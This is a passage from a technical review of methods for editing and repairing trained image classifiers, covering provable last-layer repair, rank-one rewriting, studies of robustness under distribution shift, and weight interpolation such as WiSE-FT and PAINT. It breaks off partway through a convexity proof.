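Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, after reducing it to nine ImageNet classes. Before the repair, it correctly classified 93.6% of the ordinary validation photographs of these classes, but only 18.6% of the 752 ImageNet-A pictures of them. The researchers tried to repair each of ten layers separately so that the network would classify every listed picture correctly. With up to 400 pictures listed, every layer had a solution. With all 752, the solver found solutions for seven layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

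Tao and colleagues then repaired two full-size networks with all 1,000 classes, ResNet-152 and VGG19. They used 50 misclassified pictures from ImageNet-A and, separately, 50 foggy pictures from ImageNet-C. The doubled-network method ran out of memory on these tasks.

For vision transformers, *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) returns to the last layer and makes the program much smaller. It changes only the rows of W for classes that occur among the listed images. For each image, the new score of the correct class must also exceed the highest score in the unedited network, which puts it ahead of all the classes whose rows stay fixed. For 700 images from 14 classes, this reduces the program for ViT-B/16 from 769,000 unknowns to 10,766 and the running time from almost eight hours to under five minutes, with nearly the same accuracy.

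In the main experiment, the repair set had 500 pictures per class, made from only five photographs by applying every combination of four kinds of weather, five severities and five small rotations. The other 45 validation photographs in each class, altered in the same ways, served as similar unseen images.

The table shows the main linear-program results. In every row, the repaired network classifies all the listed pictures correctly. ViT-L/32 is a larger vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

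| Study | Network | Listed pictures | Loss on ordinary photographs | Gain on similar unseen pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | SqueezeNet, 9 classes | 752 from ImageNet-A | 5.3 | not tested | 8 min |
| Tao and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 50 from ImageNet-A | 1.33 | not tested | 49 min |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19 | 50 from ImageNet-A | 0.72 | not tested | 61 min |
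| Tao and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 50 with fog | 1.32 | 19.0 | 44 min |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19 | 50 with fog | 0.02 | 23.0 | 32 min |
| Nawas and colleagues | ViT-L/32 | 2,000 with bad weather | 0.01 | 43.8 | 7 min |
| Nawas and colleagues | DeiT | 2,000 with bad weather | −0.01 | 44.8 | 6 min |
| Nawas and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 2,000 with bad weather | 11.28 | 52.9 | 31 min |
| Nawas and colleagues | VGG19 | 2,000 with bad weather | 1.03 | 50.1 | 10 min |

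The gains cannot be compared across studies, because Nawas and colleagues tested new photographs, while Tao and colleagues tested only the same 50 photographs with lighter and heavier fog. Neither they nor Sotoudeh and Thakur measured a gain for ImageNet-A, on the grounds that its pictures share no fault from which a repair could generalise.

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers but not convolutional networks, and they leave the reason open. The ResNet-152 results support this, with losses of up to 21 points on larger repair sets. The VGG19 results fit less well, because although the network had very large losses when the repair involved fine-tuning, it lost less than two points with the linear program alone, even with 10,000 listed pictures.

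### Comparison with fine-tuning

On the 752 ImageNet-A pictures, fine-tuning all of SqueezeNet's weights also corrected every picture, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 to 15 points and took between 82 and 153 minutes. Fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early did not lower ordinary accuracy, but it left about 80% of the pictures misclassified. The linear program's 5.3-point loss, however, comes from editing the best layer, and editing the worst one lost 58.8 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer using the same 500 or so photographs they used to measure the loss, so the 5.3-point figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

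For the 2,000 weather pictures from four classes, Nawas and colleagues compared four ways to repair ViT-L/32.

| Method | Loss on ordinary photographs | Gain on similar unseen pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, last layer | 0.01 | 43.8 | 7 min |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.22 | 53.4 | 9 min |
| Brief fine-tuning, then the linear program | 0.08 | 49.1 | 9 min |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 76.80 | 24.7 | 142 min |

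Full fine-tuning is a poor baseline because it left the network with about 0.2% ordinary accuracy. A network that predicts only the four repaired classes could score at most 0.4%, so this one may have stopped recognising nearly all the others. Last-layer fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, and it generalised better than the linear program with only a small loss of ordinary accuracy. It also ran until every listed picture was correct, so its result satisfies the same condition, although such training is not guaranteed to finish.

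The trade-off is sharper when the listed images cover many classes. With 2,000 foggy pictures from 400 classes, the linear program lowered ViT-L/32's ordinary accuracy by only 0.12 points and raised its accuracy on unseen foggy pictures by 5.4 points, but it took 42 hours. Last-layer fine-tuning took 53 seconds and raised foggy accuracy by 11.5 points, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.7 points. Users who need to preserve ordinary accuracy therefore have a reason to choose the linear program despite the wait.

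### The case for guarantees

It is easy to guarantee correct predictions for a fixed list of images, but the guarantee may not help with any others. Tao and colleagues built a lookup table that stored the right answers for 100 foggy handwritten digits. It took under a second to build, was always right on those digits and did no damage to other predictions, but it didn't help with any other foggy digit. Ordinary fine-tuning can also be checked by running the network on the listed images. Provable repair is therefore useful mainly because it finds a solution without trial and error, keeps the weight change small and, in some versions, can prove that no change to a given layer would correct every listed image.

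An experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur with foggy digits shows these advantages and their limits. With one setting, fine-tuning raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by 60 points and lowered it on clear ones by 3.2. The linear program did worse when applied to the last layer, with a gain of 46 points and a loss of 5.9. With another setting, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points, and in one run with fewer examples it never found a repair. The linear program had no such settings to tune, but its results depended on which layer it edited.

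A guarantee is stronger when it covers a whole region of inputs. In the same experiment, each listed item was a line between a clear digit and its foggy version, so the repaired network had to classify every blend of the two correctly. The program needs to check only finitely many points, because the network is linear within any region where its activation pattern is fixed, and its scores at the corners of that region limit the scores in between. Tao and colleagues extended this to regions with more dimensions. In 102 seconds, they repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only five inputs so that it provably obeys five safety rules across the entire valid input space.

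Images have too many dimensions for an edit to guarantee predictions across a region in which every pixel can vary. If all 784 pixels of a small digit picture may vary independently, the region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Tao and colleagues let only 16 pixels vary, and the edit still took more than three and a half hours. A region can also miss the images the user has in mind. When they used regions spanned by seven rotated copies of a digit, the guarantee covered pixel-by-pixel blends of those copies, which differ from the rotations in between. Accuracy on the same digits, rotated in steps of one degree, rose from 35.8% to 99.3%, so some rotated digits were still misclassified.

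Newer methods change what the guarantee covers. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses bounds on the network's outputs over a whole set around an input to remove discrimination against individuals. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) constrain a network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes. They tested this on ImageNet ResNets with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of a picture behind a prediction. Such a constraint can limit what a prediction depends on for the chosen pictures, but it does not by itself make the label correct. *WARP* (2026) brings guaranteed repair to the inner layers of language transformers.

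Users of any of the ImageNet repairs above must rely on measurements for sketches, new scenes and unlisted corruptions, and these measurements are incomplete. Nawas and colleagues measured damage on clear photographs of all 1,000 classes, but tested bad-weather pictures only from the classes they had repaired, so they would have missed new errors on foggy pictures of other classes.

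## Does editing reduce accuracy on shifted images?

In the most direct comparison so far, Brown and colleagues (2023) found that editing a network tends to lower its accuracy on unfamiliar images from the original task, and that the loss depends on the editing method and the layer edited. The size of the losses and the reasons some methods do better than others are harder to determine, partly because the study shows the losses only in plots.

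### The experiment

Brown and colleagues edited VGG16 and vision transformers. Most of their editing tasks follow the concept-and-style design of Santurkar and colleagues, in which an edit should, for example, make a network treat a wooden wheel like an ordinary one. They paired 17 concepts with eight styles to make 136 editing sets. To shift the images, they applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at five strengths, which gives 95 corrupted versions of each test set and 12,920 in total.

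Although there are many results, they are not fully independent. A wooden wheel and a wooden road share a style, and the same road appears in eight styles. If edits involving wood happened to do more harm than others, this would affect 17 of the sets. The 136 faults are also all of one type, an object or surface with an unusual appearance. They provide little evidence about edits that correct a confusion between two kinds of ball, or a label that comes from a handwritten word.

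### Direct low-rank editing and its rivals

The study compares four main methods for making a layer respond to the restyled picture as it does to the original. The methods differ in how much of the network they can change. The last column gives the number of adjustable values, excluding biases, for an edit to VGG16's last convolutional layer, treated as a 4,608-by-512 matrix.

| Method | What may change | Adjustable values |
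|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, rank one | One layer, in a direction that the key and the matrix C determine | 4,608 |
| Direct low-rank editing, rank one | One layer, in a direction found during the edit | 5,120 |
| Local fine-tuning | All weights of one layer | about 2.4 million |
| Global fine-tuning | All weights from the first layer to the chosen one | about 14.7 million |

Rewriting is the method behind the snow edit. It computes the direction C⁻¹k* in advance and then searches only for the column Λ. Direct low-rank editing skips this formula. It writes the weight change as UVᵀ, where U and V are matrices with only a few columns, and gradient descent adjusts both of them to

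minimise ‖v* − f(k*; W + UVᵀ)‖ over U and V.

With one column each, the result is again a rank-one edit. The user no longer needs to compute C from thousands of old pictures, but the objective contains nothing about them.

The small example used earlier to derive the rewriting formula shows why this matters. W was the identity matrix, the memory held four old keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), and the edit had to change the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 2). If U is (0, 1), any V whose two entries add up to one makes this change.

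| V | Change for the common key (1, 0) | Change for the rare key (0, 1) | Total squared change over the five old keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8), the rewriting solution | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All three rank-one edits do what the user asked, but the last disturbs the old outputs five times as much as the first. Gradient descent that starts near zero would probably end close to (0.5, 0.5), the edit that ignores C, because each step changes V only along the key (1, 1).

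In this simple case of a linear layer with one key, local fine-tuning with plain gradient descent also produces a rank-one change, without being constrained to, because the gradient of the whole weight matrix is a column times the row k*ᵀ. Rewriting therefore differs from the other two methods in its use of C, not in its low rank. Real edits involve many keys and a non-linear step, which allow fine-tuning to make more complicated changes.

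### Losses on the original task

On the original task, rewriting lost less accuracy under shift than local fine-tuning did. This is a good comparison because both methods change a single layer and their accuracy losses on this task are measured against the unedited network.

In their conclusion, Brown and colleagues also present rewriting as better than full fine-tuning. But the original-task plot they cite labels only rewriting and local fine-tuning, so the claim about full fine-tuning has less support. Results depended on the layer as well as the method, so a ranking of methods at one layer may not hold at another.

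They also report that editing nearly always degrades robustness. This describes how often accuracy falls, but the typical loss could be a tenth of a point or ten points. Almost any change that ignores the rest of the task would probably cause some loss, because training has already adjusted the weights to work together on ImageNet, and pictures of wooden wheels contain no information about how to distinguish dogs from furniture.

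The original-task penalty includes any general loss of accuracy, so the edits may not have reduced robustness in particular. An edited network may be less accurate overall but no more sensitive to fog than the original.

### Losses on the editing task

The edited networks also lost accuracy on the editing images when Brown and colleagues corrupted those images. This is weaker evidence that editing made the networks more fragile, because the loss was not compared with that of unedited networks, and corruption would normally lower accuracy even if editing had made no network more fragile.

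The ranking of the methods would be the same with the missing control, as long as they all start from the same unedited network. Subtracting that network's own loss would change every penalty by the same amount. But the ranking favours weak edits. In the invented example of vehicles on snow, an edit that changed nothing would have a penalty of −15 points, which looks better than the −20 of the edit that greatly improved accuracy on the blurred pictures.

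The original-task penalty favours weak edits too, since an edit that does nothing has a penalty of zero. Rewriting may therefore lose less accuracy partly because it changes the model less. In tests by Santurkar and colleagues, rewriting succeeded on other classes, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. However, they compared it with fine-tuning on class labels, not with fine-tuning that matches features.

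### Overlapping pictures and a centring step

Brown and colleagues disclose two problems with their experiments. One is that the editing sets overlap with ImageNet's validation photographs, by 0.215% on average and 1.04% at most. If these are shares of the 50,000 validation photographs, the overlap is about 108 photographs on average and 520 at most.

The overlap can hardly explain the losses. A network may do better on pictures used to edit it, which would make the losses look smaller. Even if every overlapping picture went from wrong to right, accuracy would rise by only about 0.2 points on average and one point in the worst case. This could matter when comparing two methods that differ by a fraction of a point. The overlap affects ImageNet-C, which was built from the validation photographs, but not ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, whose pictures come from elsewhere.

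The other problem is that the rewriting code mean-centres a set of vectors by subtracting their average from each one, a step that does not appear in the derivation of the rewriting formula. Centring can completely change the direction that best represents the vectors. For example, the keys (5, 1) and (5, −1) share a strong first feature, and the single direction that best represents them is (1, 0). Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), for which the best direction is (0, 1). An edit along this new direction would act on how the keys differ instead of what they have in common.

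Whether real edits are this sensitive depends on the keys and on where the code does the centring. Rewriting outperformed local fine-tuning with the code as it ran, but a version that followed the formula exactly might do better or worse. The centring could also explain a small gap between rewriting and direct low-rank editing.

### Missing shifts and later tests

The original-task tests leave out ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the ImageNet-9 backgrounds, and the editing-task tests use only corruptions. The original-task tests do include the drawings in ImageNet-R, but the reported average also covers paintings, toys and tattoos, so it doesn't separate out the effect on drawings. This gap matters particularly for rewriting, because its matrix C may give the features of sketches little protection.

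Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the same methods, and later work on editing has mostly tested other things. In 2025, Kim and Do used the same photographs of vehicles on snow with three CLIP vision transformers. They estimate how snow shifts a network's features by comparing a few pictures with and without snow, then train part of one transformer block to remove that shift. These are the average accuracies over the seven classes in their main comparisons.

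| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Retraining on class labels | 55.8% | 55.8% | 75.3% |
| Matching features picture by picture | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Removing the snow shift, in the weights | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| A random shift of the same size, in the weights | 26.2% | 16.2% | 49.7% |

These edits clearly improve accuracy on real snow, with gains of 17 to 23 points for the snow-shift method. Its lead over picture-by-picture matching is much less certain, because accuracy varies by around 20 points between classes and each class has only 20 pictures. Kim and Do add to the evidence that edits fix their targets, but the main part of their paper has no results for the edited networks on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so it doesn't show how the edits affect accuracy on other unusual images.

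### Fine-tuning on one shift and testing on others

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested several of the missing shifts, including sketches, in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. They studied ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of pictures instead of targeted edits, so their work is not a replication, but it helps test whether changing a trained network's weights nearly always makes it worse on shifted images.

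They used eight variants of ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and two sets of photographs that a program had turned into cartoons and drawings. In each round, they fine-tuned a network on one set for ten passes and tested it on the other seven. The score for a round is

robustness improvement = the average over the seven other sets of (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy before).

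Each term is the same subtraction as in the original-task penalty, so this score has an unedited control. The table gives results in percentage points for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet images and many altered copies of them.

| Method | What it changes | Average of all eight rounds | After training on ImageNet-A | After training on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | +1.3 | −4.0 | +4.4 |
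| LoRA | Small low-rank additions | +0.9 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| Linear probing | The head only | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Visual prompting | Pixels added to every picture, no weights | −4.5 | −9.1 | −1.6 |
| EWC | All weights, with a penalty for changing important ones | +2.8 | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| LwF | All weights, with a penalty for changing old outputs | +3.1 | 0.0 | +4.6 |

For this network, even full fine-tuning on sketches raised average accuracy on the other shifts, so a broad weight change doesn't have to reduce accuracy on unfamiliar images. But the effect depended heavily on the training images, and full fine-tuning on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet (−2.7) lowered accuracy.

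The gains are probably somewhat inflated. The largest, 5.9 points, came from full fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, which consists of corrupted validation photographs. The cartoon and drawing sets are also made from validation photographs, so the network had already seen many of the test scenes with their labels. Training on sketches gives a similar advantage when the test is ImageNet-R. This overlap is less of a concern for the losses after training on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which are both collections of new photographs.

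Networks that began as CLIP models did much worse. Hwang and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture but different pretraining, all later trained on ImageNet. Before fine-tuning on the small shifted sets, the network pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures, was the most accurate on sketches, at 55.4% against 28.0% for the ImageNet-only network. Fine-tuning then reduced its accuracy so much that its average under shift fell below that of networks with less pretraining. The effect also appeared with 400 million captioned pictures, but not with 100 million or in the ordinary supervised networks in the study.

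In one example, two ViT-B/16 networks had broadly similar accuracy under shift before training on ImageNet-R. With that training, the one pretrained on LAION-2B lost much more accuracy on the other datasets, while the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, improved on ImageNet-Sketch. Drawings shared by ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may account for part of that improvement, but both networks trained on them, so the drawings don't explain the difference between the networks.

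These results conflict less with those of Brown and colleagues than their opposite signs suggest. Fine-tuning on 50,000 sketches teaches a network what a thousand classes look like in an unfamiliar style. An edit that uses a few pictures of wooden wheels doesn't teach this, and it can change the network's other abilities only by accident. An edit can also help on a shift when it uses enough varied examples, as in the repairs that Nawas and colleagues made with foggy pictures from 400 classes.

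Adjusting a network's class scores may recover some of the accuracy lost to editing. Hwang and colleagues cite research on fine-tuning with only some of a network's classes, which found that errors on the missing classes came mostly from badly balanced scores. The features were largely intact, and adjusting the scores afterwards restored much of the accuracy. Edits usually use examples from one or a few classes, so a user who finds a loss after an edit could check for the same imbalance before discarding the edited network.

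### Do more restricted updates do less harm?

Brown and colleagues suggest that methods which restrict the update more preserve more of the original robustness. An early version of their work, the 2023 workshop paper *Robustness of edited neural networks*, reports as a main finding that techniques which modify less of the model preserve robustness best. They are more cautious in the July 2023 revision, where they discuss cases that do not fit this explanation and tie the loss of robustness to the particular method and layer.

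The caution seems right, because "restricted" can mean several things. An edit can change few weights, change them by a small amount, keep to a low rank, or avoid the directions that old pictures use. Rewriting does the last of these on purpose, so the fact that it loses less accuracy than local fine-tuning doesn't prove that changing fewer weights helps. The example with two features also shows that a rank-one edit can still disturb a common key badly.

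Experiments on vision transformers give clearer counterexamples. In the layer search by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning attention layers harmed unrelated predictions most, even though three attention layers of a ViT-B/16 have only about 7.1 million weights, half as many as three feed-forward layers.

Changing very few weights can also do damage, because even a tiny set can affect every class. Kim and Do wanted a ViT-B/16 trained on traffic signs to stop recognising one class, and restricted training to the normalization weights of the encoder's last layer. Retraining lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from 99.2% to 57.5%, and using gradient ascent to push the network away from the unwanted class lowered it to 15.6%. With their own edit written into the weights, accuracy was 93.4%. The test images were unshifted, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to shift.

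In the snow experiment, the effect of an edit also depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. The random edits trained the same part of the network as the useful edit and were meant to shift features by the same amount. They lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on snowy vehicles by 29 points, whereas the useful edit raised it by 17.5 points.

Hwang and colleagues found that how much a restriction helps depends on the network. For the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet, full fine-tuning did slightly better on average than LoRA or linear probing, and the two methods that allow all weights to change but penalise harmful changes did better still. For the networks trained on LAION-2B, linear probing worked best. A restriction limits both what a network can lose and what it can gain, so it helps most when the network is already very good on unusual images and there are few new examples.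 Most edits to a CLIP model would meet both conditions.

The choice of layer complicates any rule about restricted updates. In 2026, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues made rank-one edits to a ResNet-18, one layer at a time, and ranked the layers by how well the edit reduced the network's false confidence. They expect no single layer to suit every fault, so their method estimates how much a very small step of the edit in each layer would narrow the gap between the network's predictions for a clean picture and an altered one. It then edits the layer with the largest estimated reduction.

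This is a sensible way to find a layer where a small change has a large effect. However, it does not directly measure harm to other images, and many unrelated predictions might also depend on the layer that responds most strongly to the edit. A user can check this by editing two or three of the highest-ranked layers separately and comparing each result with the unedited network on sketches, corrupted photographs and any other unusual images the classifier is likely to be given.

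## Can smaller or partly undone updates preserve robustness?

Users do not have to apply an edit in full. Weight interpolation takes a weighted average of the weights W before the edit and the weights W′ after it:

(1 − α)W + αW′.

Interpolating between the original weights W and the edited weights W′ gives W + α(W′ − W), which is the same as scaling the edit down. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (the original network) to 1 (the fully edited one). Testing another value of α requires no further training.

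Scaling a rank-one edit of a linear layer by α multiplies both the correction to the edited key and the unwanted change to every overlapping key by α. Interpolation can still improve the balance between them, because a predicted label changes only when one class score overtakes another. Suppose that in the picture used for the edit, the correct class trails by 1 before the edit and leads by 3 after it, and the scores change linearly with α. The label is then correct once α exceeds 0.25. Suppose the full edit also cuts the correct class's lead by 1 in unrelated pictures. At α = 1, the edit mislabels every unrelated picture with a lead below 1, but at α = 0.3 it mislabels only those with a lead below 0.3. The learned-mask method for vision transformers probably leaves room for such a reduction, since it can keep training until the correct label has a probability of 99%.

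The extra lead may still be useful, because at α = 0.3 the correct class leads by only 0.2, and a little blur could reverse that. Scaling an edit down can therefore protect performance on the original task but make the correction more fragile.

### Averaging CLIP with its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's training photographs makes it more accurate on ordinary photographs but less accurate on most shifted sets. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduces WiSE-FT, which aims to keep the gain without the loss. It fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with those of the original. The table gives accuracies for a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The last column also includes ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

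| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 68.3% | 48.2% | 77.6% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 53.1% | 80.1% | 54.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 53.9% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 63.0% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 51.8% | 73.9% | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 46.3% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 53.8% |

Full fine-tuning gained 13 points on ImageNet and lost 12 on ImageNet-R. A network halfway between the original and the fine-tuned one outperformed both on ImageNet and on all five shifted datasets.

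Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the user knows nothing about the images the model will classify. In their main experiments, the best α beat 0.5 by at most 0.4 points on the average of ordinary and shifted accuracy. The choice matters more when the user expects a particular shift. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, α = 0.5 scored 2.4 points below the best α, which was smaller. To choose α for a given shift, a user needs labelled images with that shift, separate from those in the final test.

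A second comparison, using a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14 with 336-by-336-pixel images), is between a smaller update that trains only the head and an update that is partly undone.

| Update | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 60.9% | 89.0% | 73.4% |
| Head only, α = 1 | 85.2% | 58.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| Head only, α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 63.0% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
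| All weights, α = 1 | 86.2% | 57.9% | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| All weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 64.7% | 89.4% | 76.9% |

Updating only the head avoided most of the accuracy loss under distribution shift. Updating all the weights and then undoing half of the change worked better, with higher accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. At least in this case, the size of the final change mattered more than the number of weights changed.

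In these experiments, ImageNet is the new task rather than an old one to protect. The original CLIP was already good at recognising sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes, so moving the weights back towards the original restored an existing ability. A network that mislabels buses in snow before an edit has no such ability to restore. However, interpolation also helped on satellite images and wildlife photographs, where the original CLIP scored below 30%. Under shifts in location, the halfway networks scored 3.5 and 6.2 points higher than the fully fine-tuned ones.

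Wortsman and colleagues also found that networks with similar ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with two different step sizes, the networks' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. Stopping earlier, using a smaller step size or penalising distance from the original weights did not match the best results from interpolation. The only alternative that did was another kind of weight averaging, which keeps a running average throughout training. Researchers who edit networks often choose step sizes by checking accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they too could miss large differences in robustness.

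Interpolation needs two networks whose weights correspond, including those in the head. CLIP starts with a usable head because it can build one from class names. For networks without one, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains a new head on fixed features, then uses that network as the starting point for the average. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) also tries training a fine-tuned network to imitate the averaged network's outputs. This did better than plain fine-tuning but worse than the paper's own training method, especially on shifted images. Outside image classification, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a language model to combine the early version's varied answers with the late version's accuracy.

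### Adding tasks to CLIP

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses interpolation for a purpose closer to editing. It aims to teach CLIP a task it does badly, such as reading digits, without making it worse at what it already does well. The method, PAINT, fine-tunes only the image encoder, then interpolates between the old and new weights. The class vectors come from the unchanged text encoder, so the model still accepts any list of classes.

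PAINT chooses the α that maximizes the average of two accuracies, one on held-out images from the new task and one on held-out images from ImageNet. This rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of accuracy on either task, whether the new task has 10 classes or 397. A user who cares more about the original abilities can pick a smaller α from the same test results.

The main PAINT experiments covered nine tasks, including car models, textures, traffic signs, satellite images and digits. On each task, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features beat zero-shot CLIP by more than ten points, so zero-shot CLIP had a lot of room to improve. PAINT raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 points, depending on the task, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point in every case.

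Results for the smaller ViT-B/32 show how uneven the exchange can be. The task here is to tell apart 196 models of car.

| Update | Car models | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| α = 0.5 | 75.8% | 62.0% |
| α = 1 | 79.2% | 55.2% |

Half of the update brought 83% of the gain on cars for 17% of the loss on ImageNet.

PAINT worked better for larger models, whose weights and features changed less during fine-tuning, and better for vision transformers than for ResNets of similar size. It also worked on models without CLIP's training. Ilharco and colleagues took vision transformers trained only on ImageNet and added ten digit classes to the head. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose above 99%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

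They also added the nine tasks one after another, interpolating after each, which is a larger version of the problem of successive edits. For ViT-B/32, their score was the average of ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on the nine tasks. Fine-tuning in sequence without interpolation lowered this score by 4.6 points, whereas interpolating after each task raised it by 11. Some forgetting remained, and the gap between the patched model and a set of specialised models widened as they added tasks.

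A case study by Ilharco and colleagues deals with the same fault as the "iPod" edit, CLIP's tendency to read a label instead of recognising the object. They printed wrong class names on photographs of scenes and used these to patch ViT-L/14. They then tested it on 110 real photographs of objects with handwritten notes attached. None of the objects came from the classes used for patching. Accuracy rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The test was easier than ordinary classification because the model only had to choose between the object and the word on the note.

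For ordinary accuracy, PAINT's main advantage is convenience. Ilharco and colleagues found that early stopping, smaller steps and penalties on weight changes gave similar trade-offs between the new task and ImageNet, but each setting required another training run. EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, did slightly better than PAINT's interpolation on handwritten digits and satellite images and worse on scenes. The case for interpolation is stronger under distribution shift, where Wortsman and colleagues found that it outperformed such alternatives. But the main PAINT results do not cover shifted versions of ImageNet, so a model that loses under one point on ordinary photographs could lose more on sketches.

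### Interpolating a single layer

Brown and colleagues tested some of these missing shifts and asked whether a smaller update would help. Their one-layer interpolation works like PAINT but fine-tunes only one layer. They applied both methods to CLIP's ViT-L/14 for three tasks: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in photographs) and KITTI (estimating distances in driving scenes). They measured accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R at points between the old weights and the new ones.

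Accuracy on corrupted photographs generally fell as α rose, so both kinds of update made the model less robust than the original. Which kind did better depended on the task and the measure.

| Task | Better balance of task and ImageNet accuracy | Where some single-layer updates kept more ImageNet-C accuracy than the full update |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full update | Only near α = 1 |
| SVHN | Full update | Only near α = 1 |
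| KITTI | Some updates to a single later layer | At every α measured |

Brown and colleagues reached similar conclusions from results on ImageNet-R. The advantage under corruption held only for some layers, and updating certain others did worse than the full update. The best layer for the task also varied. On SVHN, tuning later layers worked less well than tuning earlier ones, whereas on KITTI a later layer could beat the full update.

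The comparison on ImageNet-C uses the same α for both methods, so a single-layer update may keep more of the old accuracy partly because it has learned less of the new task. For MNIST and SVHN, its advantage also appears only at high α, where it is least useful, because interpolation is meant to stop well short of α = 1 if most of the gain arrives earlier. At moderate α, no single-layer update kept more corruption accuracy than the full update. KITTI is better evidence for one-layer interpolation because some layers did well on both measures.

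Brown and colleagues suggest that some of the single-layer updates may have effective robustness. On MNIST and SVHN, the full update had better ordinary accuracy for a given task accuracy. Given the usual link between ordinary and shifted accuracy, it should also have done better on corrupted photographs at every α, but near α = 1 it did not. They say this possibility needs further work, and they show the CLIP results only as curves, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

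They also interpolated narrower edits, using VGG16 and the vehicles on snow. With both local fine-tuning and direct rank-one editing, ImageNet accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as accuracy on the snowy vehicles rose. A user can therefore scale down a snow edit instead of stopping its training early. The experiment tracked ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so it does not show whether a scaled-down snow edit also does less harm on sketches or blurred pictures.

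### Why averaging weights can work

Interpolation is easiest to understand when only the head differs. For a picture with features f, the averaged head gives the scores

((1 − α)W + αW′)f = (1 − α)Wf + αW′f,

which are the weighted average of the two networks' scores. Averaging helps if the networks make different mistakes and each has a clearer preference where it is more often right. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP. On shifted images, the original model had a larger gap between its two highest scores, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs the fine-tuned one did. When the two disagreed on a shifted picture and one of them matched the average, it was more often the original. The exception was ImageNetV2, whose pictures closely resemble ImageNet's.

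When inner layers change, averaging the weights no longer averages the scores, because later layers are non-linear. If two networks start from different random weights, their average usually does no better than guessing. Averaging a network with its own fine-tuned version works much better, probably because their weights are still close together. In the main experiments with CLIP, accuracy at every α was at least as high as the weighted average of the two networks' accuracies, but there is no general proof of this. Brown and colleagues cite research on training from scratch in which the loss did not fall steadily along the line from the initial to the final weights, often when the weights had moved far.

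### What convexity proves

Brown and colleagues mention a stronger result that holds for edits to the last layer, but they don't give the proof, which is short. Let L(W) be the cross-entropy loss on the editing examples, which is low when the correct labels have high probabilities. The scores are linear in W, as in last-layer repair, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so L is convex in W. On a straight line between two sets of weights, the loss therefore never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the ends.

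Suppose the edited weights W′ minimise L. Write W_α for the interpolated weights, and take two values α < β ≤ 1. The point W_β lies between W_α and W′:

W_β = (1 − t)W_α + tW′, with t = (β − α)/(1 − α).

Convexity then gives

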